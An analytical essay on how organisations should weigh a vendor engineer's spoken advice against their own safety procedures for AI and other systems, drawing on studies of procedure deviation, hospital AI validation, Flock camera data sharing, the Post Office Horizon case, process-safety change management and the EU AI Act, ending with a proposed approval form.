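Device representatives and vendor engineers see the same product at many sites. In *Talking about Machines* (1996), the anthropologist Julian Orr described the knowledge that Xerox's photocopier technicians gained from such work. Xerox gave its technicians manuals that led them through a series of tests to a repair. Orr went with technicians on their calls and listened to them talk over meals. He found that the manuals could not cover many of the problems, because machines aged differently and customers used them differently. Technicians had to learn from the customer what had been happening and then work out what it meant.

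On one call, the machine's error codes did not match its behaviour, and the manual did not help the technician. A specialist who came to help was baffled too. They spent hours running tests and swapping stories about similar faults until they found an explanation that fitted. Technicians constantly told one another such stories, and this was how a diagnosis from one site reached people who might need it at another.

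A vendor engineer who has seen the new grading scale set off false alarms at three other companies has knowledge of this kind. The gas company has good reason to call the engineer, because its procedure can't contain that knowledge and its own staff can't acquire it by Friday morning.

But Orr's technicians could usually test an explanation on the spot. If it was wrong, the copier kept failing in front of them and the customer. An engineer who wrongly explains away an alarm may not hear for days that the leak was worse than they thought, or may never connect it with their explanation. Engineers learn much less from experience when their mistakes are that hard to see. Orr's technicians also departed from their own employer's repair manual, whereas a vendor engineer may advise someone to depart from another organisation's safety rule.

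Orr used ethnography, which records what people do at work as well as what they say about it, and can reveal knowledge that nobody would mention in a questionnaire. But the study covered only one company's technicians, and Orr did not measure whether those who relied on stories repaired more machines than those who kept to the manual.

### Why people ask a person first

People may ask an engineer before opening a document because the engineer knows more, or just because the engineer is easier to reach. Gerstberger and Allen tested the second explanation in *Criteria used by research and development engineers in the selection of an information source* (1968). They found that engineers' ratings of a source's accessibility predicted their use of it better than its technical quality did. In *Variations in decision makers' use of information sources* (1982), O'Reilly found much the same among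 staff who assessed welfare claims. They could tell which sources were better but tended to use the ones that were easier to reach.

These results support only part of the claim, because they show that people prefer accessible sources, not that they prefer asking someone to reading a document. A checklist taped to the console, for example, is easier to reach than an engineer who is asleep. The accessibility ratings are also a weak measure. A source that someone uses every day comes to feel accessible, so frequent use could be a cause of a high rating as well as a result of it.

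Hertzum and Pejtersen (2000), in *The information-seeking practices of engineers*, found that engineers' use of people and documents was more closely linked than the claim assumes. Engineers asked colleagues where to find documents and used documents to identify whom to ask. They also asked people about things that documents left out, such as why a team had chosen one design over another. Similarly, a faster search tool won't help an operator learn why the limit is three if nobody wrote the reason down.

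A deployer could find out which explanation fits its operators by displaying the relevant page of the procedure next to the alarm. If calls to the engineer fell sharply, operators had probably been calling mainly because the procedure was hard to get to. If they read the page and called anyway, they presumably wanted something it didn't contain.

Better access to procedures has had mixed results in industry. In *Investigating written procedures in process safety* (Sasangohar, Peres and colleagues, 2018), workers said that rain, wind and gloves made paper procedures hard to use outdoors. Workers at sites without handheld devices thought the devices would help. At sites that had them, some workers complained that managers used them to assign more checklists.

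### How often workers depart from procedures

Sasangohar and colleagues interviewed 72 workers at nine sites, including refineries, chemical plants, an offshore drilling vessel and an electricity company. About half complained that procedures were outdated, and about half that they contained too much information. Companies tended to add instructions after an incident without removing old ones, which caused both problems. One worker had a 50-page procedure that could have been ten pages long.

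Correcting a procedure took between a few days and three years. One worker wrote four procedures and waited almost a year for approval. By then, seven people had signed off on the text, and it no longer matched what the worker had written. About a third of those interviewed described people knowingly leaving a faulty procedure as it was, partly because they did not know how to get it changed. Such delays probably make it much more appealing to ask a vendor engineer who answers in a minute, although the interviewers did not ask about vendors.

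Interviews like these reveal people's reasons for deviating from procedures but provide little evidence of how often they do it. Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The realities of procedure deviance*, also asked 26 workers at a large chemical company to estimate how often they failed to use a procedure or to follow it exactly, and 13 administrators to estimate how often workers did so.

| | Workers | Administrators |
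|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of deviation | 30.8% | 19.8% |
| Range of estimates | 0–90% | 0–90% |
| Gave reasons to do with the task, such as how routine it was | 69% | 38% |
| Gave individual reasons, such as confidence or knowing a better way | 77% | 92% |
| Mentioned the influence of their work group | 27% | 0% |
| Mentioned unintentional deviation | 0% | 38% |

The large gap between the two averages could be due to chance, because the estimates varied so much. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 8 points in one direction to 30 in the other. The workers were also all at one site, while the administrators were spread over several. More tellingly, the three administrators who relied on internal error reports estimated deviation at only 5% on average. Error reports miss deviations that cause no trouble, so a deployer that counts incidents will probably underestimate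 how often its operators bypass a procedure.

A survey of aircraft maintenance by McDonald and colleagues (2000), *Safety management systems and safety culture in aircraft maintenance organisations*, produced a similar figure. About a third of technicians said they had not followed the official method on a recent task, often because they knew a better or quicker way. People can recall one recent task more easily than they can estimate a percentage. But both studies rely on self-reports, and some workers will have kept quiet about deviations that could get them into trouble.

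Twelve of the 26 chemical workers told Mendoza and colleagues that they deviated more from procedures on frequent tasks, and 14 that they deviated less on infrequent ones. Five said they kept closer to the procedure when the work was dangerous. An operator might well look up what to do about a rare alarm, but dismissing that alarm becomes routine once the new grading scale makes it go off several times a day.

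The evidence on experience is less consistent. According to Mendoza and colleagues, Hendricks and Peres (2021), in *Beyond human error*, surveyed workers in high-risk industries internationally and found that those with more experience deviated more. An apparently earlier report of the same project, *A Survey of Process Safety Workers' Attitudes, Behaviors, and Outcomes* (2019), had 174 respondents, mainly from oil, gas and chemicals. Mendoza and colleagues found no significant link between deviation and length of service, but their sample of 26 people was too small to contradict the larger survey. The correlation was 0.25 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.58.

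If experienced workers do deviate from written procedures more, the reason could be skill or complacency. They may not also defer more to vendor engineers, because a veteran who departs from the procedure may be just as ready to ignore the engineer. The operators most likely to do what the engineer says could be the new ones, who follow procedures closely until someone more knowledgeable tells them not to.

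Hendricks and Peres also found that workers deviated more where procedures, and the process for changing them, were poor. The Government of Alberta's *When good workers ignore the rules* traces much deliberate rule-breaking to faulty procedures, training or pressure at work, and describes most of the workers who do it as conscientious. On this evidence, a deployer whose operators keep calling the vendor's engineer for permission to continue should check the procedure before disciplining anyone.

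Workers in the Hendricks and Peres survey who deviated more also reported more incidents and near misses. This partly answers Dekker's objection to studies that start from accidents, since the survey included people who had had none. The correlation does not show that deviating caused the incidents, because a worker with a badly written procedure and a dangerous job could easily have more of both. Ashraf (2026), in *Performance Analysis Technique*, cites earlier research in which departures from procedure made work more productive without adding risk. A percentage of tasks done differently from the written method includes both such improvements and dangerous shortcuts. None of these surveys separated deviations workers chose themselves from those a vendor's engineer had recommended.

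## Evidence from deployed AI and business software

No study appears to have examined operators' choices directly. Surveys and official records do show how well some deployers can judge an AI system without its vendor, and what has happened when the vendor controlled the settings or was the only party able to explain a fault.

### How far hospitals can judge their own AI

The most useful surveys cover US hospitals. Many hospitals use predictive AI to estimate, for example, an inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The operator is the nurse or doctor who sees the score, and the vendor is often the company that supplies the hospital's electronic health records.

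In a 2025 study quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models and that 79% of those had models from their records vendor. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to run tests, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health.

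Testing had become more common by 2024. In that year's American Hospital Association survey, 71% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier. The share that had done so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. But 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested accuracy. The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's IT, so a nurse on the night shift is unlikely to know more than these respondents did.

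In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed the 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. By then 69% used predictive AI, and 74% of those got at least some of it from their records vendor. Just over half of the hospitals using it also had their own models, though the researchers think most of these were modified commercial products. But a hospital that adapts models must have someone who understands them and could give an operator a second opinion. Only 29% of hospitals using generative AI, which writes text such as discharge summaries, had their own models. Independent hospitals were much less likely than members of hospital groups to develop either kind of AI, so their staff probably depend on the vendor most.

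Records of what an AI system did are also patchy. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident that they could produce a complete AI audit trail within 30 days. An operator who disagrees with an engineer about a recent update needs one within minutes. In December 2025 the US government proposed dropping the requirement that certified records software come with "model cards", which summarise how an AI model works and how well it performs. Without the cards, hospitals would have less vendor information to compare with their own results.

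*When is AI “just another innovation”?* points out that vendors often also control updates and performance monitoring, which limits how far a customer can inspect a system independently. It adds that hospitals had similar problems with other digital products before AI.

### What a local test gives the operator

Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records software, publishes accuracy figures for its predictive models. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared those figures with results from 22 independent studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. The usual measure of accuracy is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. This probability is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for a coin toss.

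| Epic model | Epic's figure | Independent studies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The sepsis model did worst where accuracy matters a great deal. The independent studies produced eleven separate results for it, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Epic's figures came from three sites, and the lower results don't mean it invented them, because models often do worse on patients unlike the ones they learned from, and the studies may have defined sepsis differently. Epic's figure for the deterioration model held up well, so a hospital would also have been wrong to distrust everything the vendor told it.

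A nurse whose hospital hasn't tested the sepsis model has only the vendor's figure and personal experience to go on, and personal experience is weaker evidence than it seems. A University of Michigan study found that, at one common alarm setting, only 12% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. If a nurse there saw twenty false alerts in a row and told the engineer that the model must be broken, the engineer could truthfully reply that this would happen about 8% of the time even if the model were working as usual (0.88^20 ≈ 0.08). The nurse may still be right, but showing it would require the records of many more patients.

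Local results matter even more when an engineer recommends moving an alarm threshold. In one study of the deterioration model at seven hospitals, an alarm at a score of 41 caught 50% of the patients who deteriorated, and 6% of its alarms were correct. Raising the threshold to 54 made 14% of the alarms correct but caught only 24% of the patients. By these figures, the higher threshold removes about four-fifths of the false alarms, so an engineer who recommends it is offering a tired ward a real benefit. But the alarm then misses 76% of deteriorating patients instead of 50%.

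The right threshold depends on how many false alarms the nurses can handle and on what else would reveal a deteriorating patient. The hospital knows more about both than the vendor does. But a nurse who hears only about the false alarms has no obvious reason to object to changing the threshold. The hospital can give the nurse a reason if it has measured how the change affects both false alarms and missed deterioration in its own patients.

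The gas company's pilot was a local test, but Tuesday's update made its results out of date. On Friday morning, the operator is therefore in much the same position as a nurse in a hospital that never ran a local test.

### Camera settings that the police had not approved

Threshold changes inside hospitals rarely become public, but cases involving Flock Safety are better documented. Flock is an American company whose cameras photograph passing cars and read their licence plates. Police can search the results, including those from other agencies' cameras if the owners allow it. California law bars local police from sharing this data outside the state, so whether a department is breaking the law can depend on one software setting.

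Mountain View, in Silicon Valley, had a stricter policy that required its police chief, or someone the chief appointed, to approve every agency that got access. According to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), Flock turned on nationwide searching for the city's first camera between August and November 2024 without the police department's permission or knowledge. Federal agencies then ran searches that included the camera. Nobody can tell whether they obtained any plate numbers, because Flock did not keep the records.

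A second setting opened 29 of the city's 30 cameras to California agencies that the chief had not approved. The police turned the setting off on 5 January 2026, about 17 months after the first camera went live. Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026) reports that more than 250 unapproved agencies ran about 600,000 searches between December 2024 and December 2025. Many of these searches probably covered a large number of cities at once, so the total is weak evidence of how often anyone was looking for a car in Mountain View.

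Flock had noticed the nationwide setting and switched it off without telling the chief, according to KTVU's *2 Bay Area mayors disagree over ending Flock surveillance contracts*. The chief told the Mountain View Voice that an early warning would have let the department change course within months, and it might also have led someone to check the other setting.

The Mountain View police had been auditing the system regularly, but mostly to see whether their own officers were misusing it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but have little of its substance. Mountain View's audits did check something real, but they couldn't reveal a change made by the vendor because nobody was regularly comparing the settings with the policy.

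The cause is less clear in Ventura County. The sheriff's office had disabled nationwide searching in June 2023, but the feature was active again from 19 February to 19 March 2025. According to the Ventura County Sheriff's Office, outside agencies queried the county's data just over 364,000 times in those four weeks and mentioned immigration enforcement in the stated reason for 299 of the queries. CBS News' *Flock license plate readers shared data with out-of-state agencies* reports that Flock told the office a county employee, a Flock employee or a software bug could have reactivated the feature. The sheriff's office investigated and ruled out its own staff, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

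In *Flock implements enhanced guardrails across California* (2026), Flock Safety expresses regret and says that gaps in earlier technical logs make some of the causes impossible to determine. In a letter to California agencies, the company said it had disabled nationwide searching for all of them in March 2025, which may have ended the exposure in Ventura County. The county learned of the problem only about a year later and now checks its settings and access logs every day. There were about 13,000 queries a day, so a daily check in 2025 would have prevented most of the 364,000 queries.

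The police chief in nearby Oxnard told CBS News that the department had relied on Flock's established security protocols. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn against that kind of reliance in *Unsafe at any AUC*, arguing that accepting a manufacturer's assurance that failure is unlikely gives people a false sense of control. Their examples of organisations misjudging risk include the Therac-25 case.

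Santa Barbara County handled information from Flock better. When Flock warned customers that the nationwide setting had come on by itself in some places, the sheriff's office reviewed its own settings and logs and found that sharing had stayed off, according to *Santa Barbara County Sheriff’s Office Provides Update on ALPR Information Sharing*. This check was limited because the logs came from the vendor's system, and in Mountain View the vendor hadn't kept any.

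These cases are evidence that a vendor with access to a system can defeat a written rule without talking to anyone. They are not evidence of deference, because no one at Flock persuaded an officer to ignore the policy and the officers didn't know that anything had changed. If the gas company's engineer had merged the two lowest grades without mentioning it, the operator would have had no reason to call anyone.

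### Branch accounts that only the supplier could explain

Fujitsu supplied Britain's Post Office with an accounting system called Horizon. It was not AI, but its users depended on others to explain it. From about 2000, subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, found unexplained shortfalls in their Horizon accounts, and the Post Office held them responsible for the money. More than 900 people were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

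Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000. She followed the instructions, and the shortfall on her screen doubled. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. Other subpostmasters told the public inquiry that helpline staff had assured them nobody else was having such problems. Atomic Energy of Canada gave the hospital in Tyler much the same assurance about the Therac-25, and neither the subpostmasters nor the hospital had a way to check what they were told.

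In two 2019 judgments, High Court judge Peter Fraser explained why the branches were so dependent. A subpostmaster could not register a dispute about a shortfall in Horizon itself and had to ring the helpline. The reports available in a branch did not have enough information to trace the cause. Fujitsu's staff could also alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

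The inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, concluded in the first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate. Subpostmasters couldn't test the supplier's explanations, and the Post Office, which had deployed the system, took the supplier's side.

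That makes Horizon a poor guide to how often operators defer voluntarily. Subpostmasters who paid back money they didn't owe may have done so without believing the helpline, because they could lose their branch or be prosecuted if they refused. Horizon is more useful for showing why operators need records that don't come from the vendor's system. The gas company's hourly regrading gives its operator such a record. Subpostmasters could count the cash in the drawer, but they had no independent record of the transactions that were supposed to add up to it.

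### Vendors as a check on their customers

Vendors sometimes detect misuse by the customer's own staff. In 2026 Flock introduced a tool that finds and reports unusual searches to the agency, such as an officer repeatedly looking up the same plate or searching while off duty. The police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees after the tool flagged possible misuse, according to AJC's *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (2026). DeKalb County suspended eight employees after an audit, and a dispatch supervisor in Conyers faces criminal charges.

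The tool was optional at first, and only about a third of Flock's customers turned it on. FOX 13 News' *Flock adds new guardrails* reports that Flock then made it compulsory for all police users. The same article describes a Florida officer accused of searching for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times in less than two years. The tool is supposed to detect repeated searches of this kind.

Flock could impose it because the company controls the software its customers use, but that control also made the sharing errors in Mountain View possible. A deployer that locked its vendor out completely would avoid such errors but also lose helpful changes. It would be better off knowing about every change the vendor makes, including the good ones.

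OpenAI made a similar argument about people when it described its agreement with the US defence department in early 2026. It listed engineers with security clearances, working alongside the government, as one protection against misuse of its models, along with technical safeguards and contract terms. The agreement allowed the department to use the models for all lawful purposes within stated limits. Critics objected that the law permits a good deal of surveillance and that outsiders would struggle to tell whether the limits were working.

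The argument has some force, because an engineer on site can notice a use that nobody at the vendor's headquarters would see, and can explain to an operator what the model does badly. Device representatives did something similar when they warned surgeons against misplacing a plate. But noticing a problem is only useful if the engineer can get someone to act on it, which Morton Thiokol's engineers could not do before the *Challenger* launch. An engineer who objects to what the defence department is doing would likewise need the support of an employer that wants to keep the contract.

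An engineer's value as a check on the customer is also weak evidence about cases where the engineer is mistaken. The gas company's engineer might well stop an operator from switching off the hourly regrading to save time and still be wrong about Tuesday's update.

### Callers who only pretend to be support staff

Criminals also exploit people's willingness to follow technical support. In June 2025 Google warned that callers posing as IT support were persuading companies' employees to connect a doctored data-export tool to Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records. Two months later Google disclosed that the attackers had got into one of its own Salesforce databases and copied the contact details of small and medium-sized businesses. Such a caller needs the employee to skip the approval required before new software can read company data. The employee may see connecting the tool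 as a routine part of fixing a fault, especially when a seemingly expert caller patiently explains which buttons to press.

Attackers can also trick support staff. In a lawsuit filed in July 2025, the cleaning-products company Clorox accused Cognizant, which ran its IT help desk, of giving an attacker access in 2023. According to Clorox, the attacker phoned claiming to be an employee, and the help desk reset passwords without the identity checks that Clorox's written procedure required. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant denied responsibility and said that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, not to protect its network.

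Neither case involved an operator weighing an engineer's advice against a safety rule, and impersonators are presumably a tiny share of the people who call a control room. However, both attacks relied on people doing what a knowledgeable caller asked without verifying it, the same habit that makes good support efficient. Call-back verification would stop many such callers. Without it, a stranger who called the gas company's operator and mentioned Tuesday's update and the new five-step scale would have sounded just like the engineer's colleague.

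## Turning verbal advice into an approved change

A phone call cannot change the gas company's suspension rule, even when the caller is the real engineer and the advice is correct, because someone at the company has to approve the change. Chemical plants have long had the same problem, and since 1992 US law has required those that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to use a procedure called management of change.

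### How the US process-safety rule works

The requirement is paragraph (l) of the US regulation 29 CFR 1910.119. It applies to processes that involve listed chemicals above set quantities, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. It would not cover software that grades leak reports, but a deployer could adopt most of it unchanged.

Employers must have a written procedure for managing changes to the chemicals, technology, equipment, operating procedures or facilities of such a process. The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a valve for another that meets the same specification. Under the non-binding guidance attached to the regulation, revising a computer program or changing an alarm counts as a change. By that standard, the gas company has two changes to manage. The vendor made the first on Tuesday, when the new model version went live, and the engineer is proposing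 a second by asking the operator to disregard the count.

The employer's procedure must address five matters before a change takes effect:

- **Technical basis.** The engineer would have to give grounds for thinking that harmless half-steps explain tonight's count.
- **Effect on safety and health.** The company would have to work out whether the altered check could still detect dangerous underrating.
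- **Changes to operating procedures.** Someone would have to write down exactly what the operator should now count.
- **Duration.** The change could last until the morning, for example, or be permanent.
- **Authorisation.** The company would have to settle who must approve it.

The employer must also inform and train the people affected before they start running the changed process. The gas company's operator didn't learn what Tuesday's update had done until the engineer explained it after the alarm.

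The first two questions can help distinguish between fixes that sound equally good on the phone. Suppose the engineer suggests raising the limit from three to eight. If harmless half-steps affect one report in twenty-five, eight is the lowest limit that makes false alarms as rare as they were before the update. The company could instead keep the limit at three and count only reports that the agent graded at least a full step too low. Either fix would stop most of the false alarms.

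Suppose a fault makes the agent underrate another 6% of reports by a full step or more. With a limit of eight, the hourly check would have about a 12% chance of detecting the fault each hour, so detection would take about eight hours on average. If the check counted only full steps, it would have a 58% chance each hour and take less than two hours on average. An engineer could recommend the higher limit in good faith without doing this calculation.

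Temporary changes need the same review. The guidance attributes a number of catastrophes to them and warns that they tend to become permanent if nobody controls them. It advises employers to set and monitor a time limit, and to make sure equipment and procedures return to their original state afterwards.

The regulation has no exemption for emergencies either, and deals with them mainly by requiring employers to plan ahead. Written operating procedures must cover emergency operations, state the conditions that require an emergency shutdown, and make qualified operators responsible for carrying it out. A shutdown under those conditions follows the approved procedure and needs no new approval, but operating outside the established limits does. At the gas company, the operator could therefore suspend the agent at once but would need approval to keep it running. The regulation sets no minimum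 time for a review, so an employer can create a faster process for urgent changes as long as someone addresses the five matters first.

### Spoken advice in aviation and nuclear power

Aircraft mechanics sometimes cannot carry out a manufacturer's instruction as written. After the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, investigators found some indication that a mechanic had tried to grease a jackscrew in the tail but that dried grease had blocked the fitting. The jackscrew failed for lack of lubrication. The accident led to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Aircraft Design* (2013), in which a task force of manufacturers, airlines and US regulators reviewed how mechanics report such problems.

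The task force quotes a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handbook for inspectors, which says an airline's manual must tell mechanics what to do when a maintenance instruction is wrong, including when the aircraft needs immediate work. The procedure must include documenting the error and ensuring that any deviation is validated and acceptable to the FAA. So a manufacturer's spoken advice alone can't replace the approved instruction.

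Manufacturers on the task force answered airlines' questions through secure message systems, which could pass a question to the right specialists and track the reply. Many airlines also adapt the manufacturer's instructions before giving them to mechanics, which gives their own engineers a chance to notice advice that doesn't suit their aircraft or workshops. The gas company's night-shift operator has no such colleagues and hears the vendor's advice directly.

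US nuclear regulations similarly require plants to do safety-related work according to documented instructions and to review changes to those instructions. They are more explicit about emergencies. Plant staff may depart from the conditions of their licence if they must act immediately to protect the public and can see no adequate way to do so within those conditions. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first, and the reactor's manufacturer can only advise that operator.

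Neither industry bans spoken advice. Pilots in the air can't wait for a revised manual, and the Air Force's procedures provided for the kind of conference call that preceded the F-35A crash at Eielson. The nuclear rule is a better model for the gas company because it identifies in advance who may approve an urgent departure, and that person works for the plant.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

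The AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems their own duties. The gas company's agent would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of gas. Amendments published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law site, confirm that an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that deployers must use the system according to the provider's instructions for use. The provider, here the vendor, is the company that develops the system and supplies it under its own name. The gas company wrote the hourly suspension rule, so it is not part of those instructions. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise the oversight measures that the provider specifies. Ignoring the hourly rule would therefore not by itself breach the duty to follow instructions, unless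 the vendor's instructions required such a check.

The engineer's advice could also contradict the vendor's own instructions, and it is unclear whether a phone call can amend them. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines instructions for use broadly, as information from the provider about a system's intended purpose and proper use. However, the Commission's *Article 13* page requires instructions to be complete, correct and clear. They must cover the system's expected accuracy, known risks, oversight measures, and any changes the provider had planned when it first assessed the system. A reassurance over the phone is unlikely to meet that standard, so a deployer that wants to rely on new advice has good reason to ask the vendor to update the instructions.

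Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator who needs the engineer's agreement to suspend the agent arguably lacks that authority.

If a deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the public authority that supervises such products. Calling the engineer is therefore not enough. Four underrated reports look like a reason to suspect a risk, since the company's own rule requires suspension at three. The company could reply that a dispatcher had reread all four and found only half-steps, but it would need a record of that check. The Act requires deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, but this requirement does not cover phone calls.

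A deployer that changes the system can take on the vendor's legal role. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or makes a "substantial modification" to it. It also becomes the provider if it gives another AI system a new purpose that makes that system high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

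If the gas company's own staff merge the two lowest grades on the engineer's advice, and this makes the agent much less accurate, the company might become the provider. The vendor would then have to supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. If the engineer makes the same change from the vendor's laptop, the vendor has presumably modified its own product. Article 25 does not specifically address changes a vendor makes at a customer's request, and it may be hard to tell afterwards which of them made the change if nobody recorded who did what. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, reports that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

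None of the duties in Articles 13, 25 and 26 applies yet. The amendments, signed on 8 July 2026, set these dates:

| Type of system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, probably including the gas company's agent | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already subject to the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Machinery is an exception, because the EU will write the corresponding requirements into its machinery law by August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The gas company's agent could therefore remain outside these rules for years, or come under them after a major update. A vendor that often replaces the underlying model may find it hard to tell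 which update counts as a significant change.

### Guidance on AI in industrial systems

Until those duties apply, operators have to rely heavily on contracts. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published voluntary advice on what to put in them, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It covers AI connected to the computers that run physical equipment, such as power grids and water plants.

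The agencies advise companies to demand details of the AI features in a vendor's product. A vendor should tell customers if it finds any indication that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Contracts should specify when the customer can switch AI features off, and the customer should control the switch. Companies should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and make sure they can fall back on manual work or conventional automation. The gas company's suspension rule is one such threshold.

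CISA and its partners advise companies to put some AI systems' recommendations through their existing change management process. This advice doesn't cover a vendor engineer's recommendations about the AI, but the same process could handle those too. The notification clause would be especially useful on the night shift, because an operator can check an engineer's explanation against known faults only if the vendor has disclosed them.

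### A procedure for the night shift

The gas company could turn these requirements into a short form for any vendor advice that conflicts with a written procedure. No published trial appears to have tested any of the form's steps on calls between operators and vendor engineers. The table gives the closest evidence for each step.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Call the engineer on a number already on file | An impostor poses as support staff | The fake support calls to Salesforce users are a reason to try it, not a test |
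| Use a recorded line | People later disagree about what the engineer said, as at Eielson | Untested; a recording helps investigators but may not improve the decision |
| Get the advice, its basis and its limits in writing | "It's safe to continue" covers questions that the engineer hasn't examined | Developers have proposed similar records for AI advice but have not tried them with operators |
| Check known-fault notices | The vendor knows something that the engineer doesn't mention | Santa Barbara County checked its camera settings after a warning from Flock |
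| Read out site conditions from a fixed list | The engineer doesn't ask about something important, such as the cold | Fixed formats for handing over patients have reduced errors in some hospital studies |
| Get approval from a named person | The operator decides alone, or the engineer waives the deployer's rule | Process-safety and nuclear rules require authorisation, which is not proof that it works |
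| Set an expiry time and a way back | A temporary fix becomes permanent | The US guidance cites past catastrophes but no trial |

The company first has to decide what happens to the agent while the operator fills in the form. Under the present rule the agent is suspended, which leaves two dispatchers to read about two hundred reports. The company could approve a reduced mode in advance, in which the agent keeps grading but a dispatcher reads every report it puts in the two lowest grades. If half the reports were in those grades, the dispatchers would have half as much to read. But they would miss an emergency the agent had placed in the middle grades, so the company would have to test the reduced mode before relying on it.

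**Calling back.** In the opening scene the operator rang the engineer, so this step is complete if the number came from the company's own list. If someone rings in, the operator should hang up and dial the listed number, never one the caller offers. Recognising the voice is not enough, because software can imitate voices. The list should also give each person's employer and the subjects on which they may advise, since a consultant trained by the vendor may know the product but not speak for the vendor. Changes to the list need checking too, because an attacker could try to get a false number added. Calling back can't help if an attacker has taken over the engineer's real phone.

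The operator should use a company phone, not a personal one as at Eielson, and tell the engineer that it records calls. An engineer who fears a lawsuit may become more guarded when recorded and stop offering useful hunches. The company could reduce that fear by agreeing with the vendor on who may listen to recordings and why.

The engineer writes the advice down in a few sentences and sends it while still on the call. They might say that Tuesday's version grades in five steps, that half-steps probably explain the four disagreements, and that they have read the release notes but not the four reports. They should also say when the advice would no longer hold, such as if any report differs by a full step. The operator can then see that someone needs to read the four reports, which a dispatcher can do in minutes. Written advice can still be wrong, as Atomic Energy of Canada's letter to the hospital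 in Yakima was.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller record for advice that language models give in industrial plants. The record includes the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence, the checks already done, the adviser's authority, the uncertainty and how to reverse the action. The paper assesses the action separately from the diagnosis, because a model can identify a fault correctly and still recommend an action that breaks a procedure. The gas company's engineer could likewise be right about the five-step scale and wrong to propose a limit of eight.

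Two more of Misra and colleagues' rules would suit the form. An adviser cannot gain authority by claiming that the situation requires it, and holding, verifying and escalating are all proper responses when the evidence is poor. However, they have built only two plant profiles, for a chemical reactor and a distillation column, and do not claim to have shown that the framework suits human operators.

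**Checking known faults.** The operator asks the vendor for its current fault notices on this model version and searches them for the symptom. If the engineer says that no other customer has reported trouble, the form should list which records the engineer searched and when. The hospital in Tyler received that assurance about the Therac-25, and it was false. Finding no reported faults is little reassurance when the version was released three days earlier, because other customers may not have noticed a fault yet.

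**Giving site conditions.** The operator reads out every item on the list, even if the engineer doesn't ask for it. The gas company's list might include the outdoor temperature, the number of reports waiting, the dispatchers on shift, the model version, recent changes to settings, and the number of alarms since the last update. The operator and engineer can use the alarm count to check the engineer's explanation, which implies about twenty alarms since Tuesday. The last item should be anything else that seems unusual, because no list can cover everything.

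A named employee of the gas company, such as the shift supervisor, should approve the change, with a named deputy as backup. The approver sees the engineer's statement and the dispatcher's interpretation of the four reports, then approves an exact instruction, such as "Until 8 a.m. on Friday, count only reports graded at least a full step too low. Suspend the agent at three." If neither of them answers within ten minutes, the existing rule applies and the agent stays suspended or in its reduced mode.

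**Expiring and reversing.** The original rule returns automatically at eight o'clock unless the day staff approve an extension. If the engineer has changed a setting, the form must record the old value and name who will restore it. At Zaragoza, the accelerator stayed in manual mode after the repair. The company should also ask whether the vendor can restore Monday's model version. That would make the old limit meaningful again, though it could bring back faults that the update fixed.

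For the permanent change, the day staff then need to repeat the pilot's measurements on the five-step scale, choose a limit, train all shifts and ask why Tuesday's update went live without a review.

### Delay and workarounds

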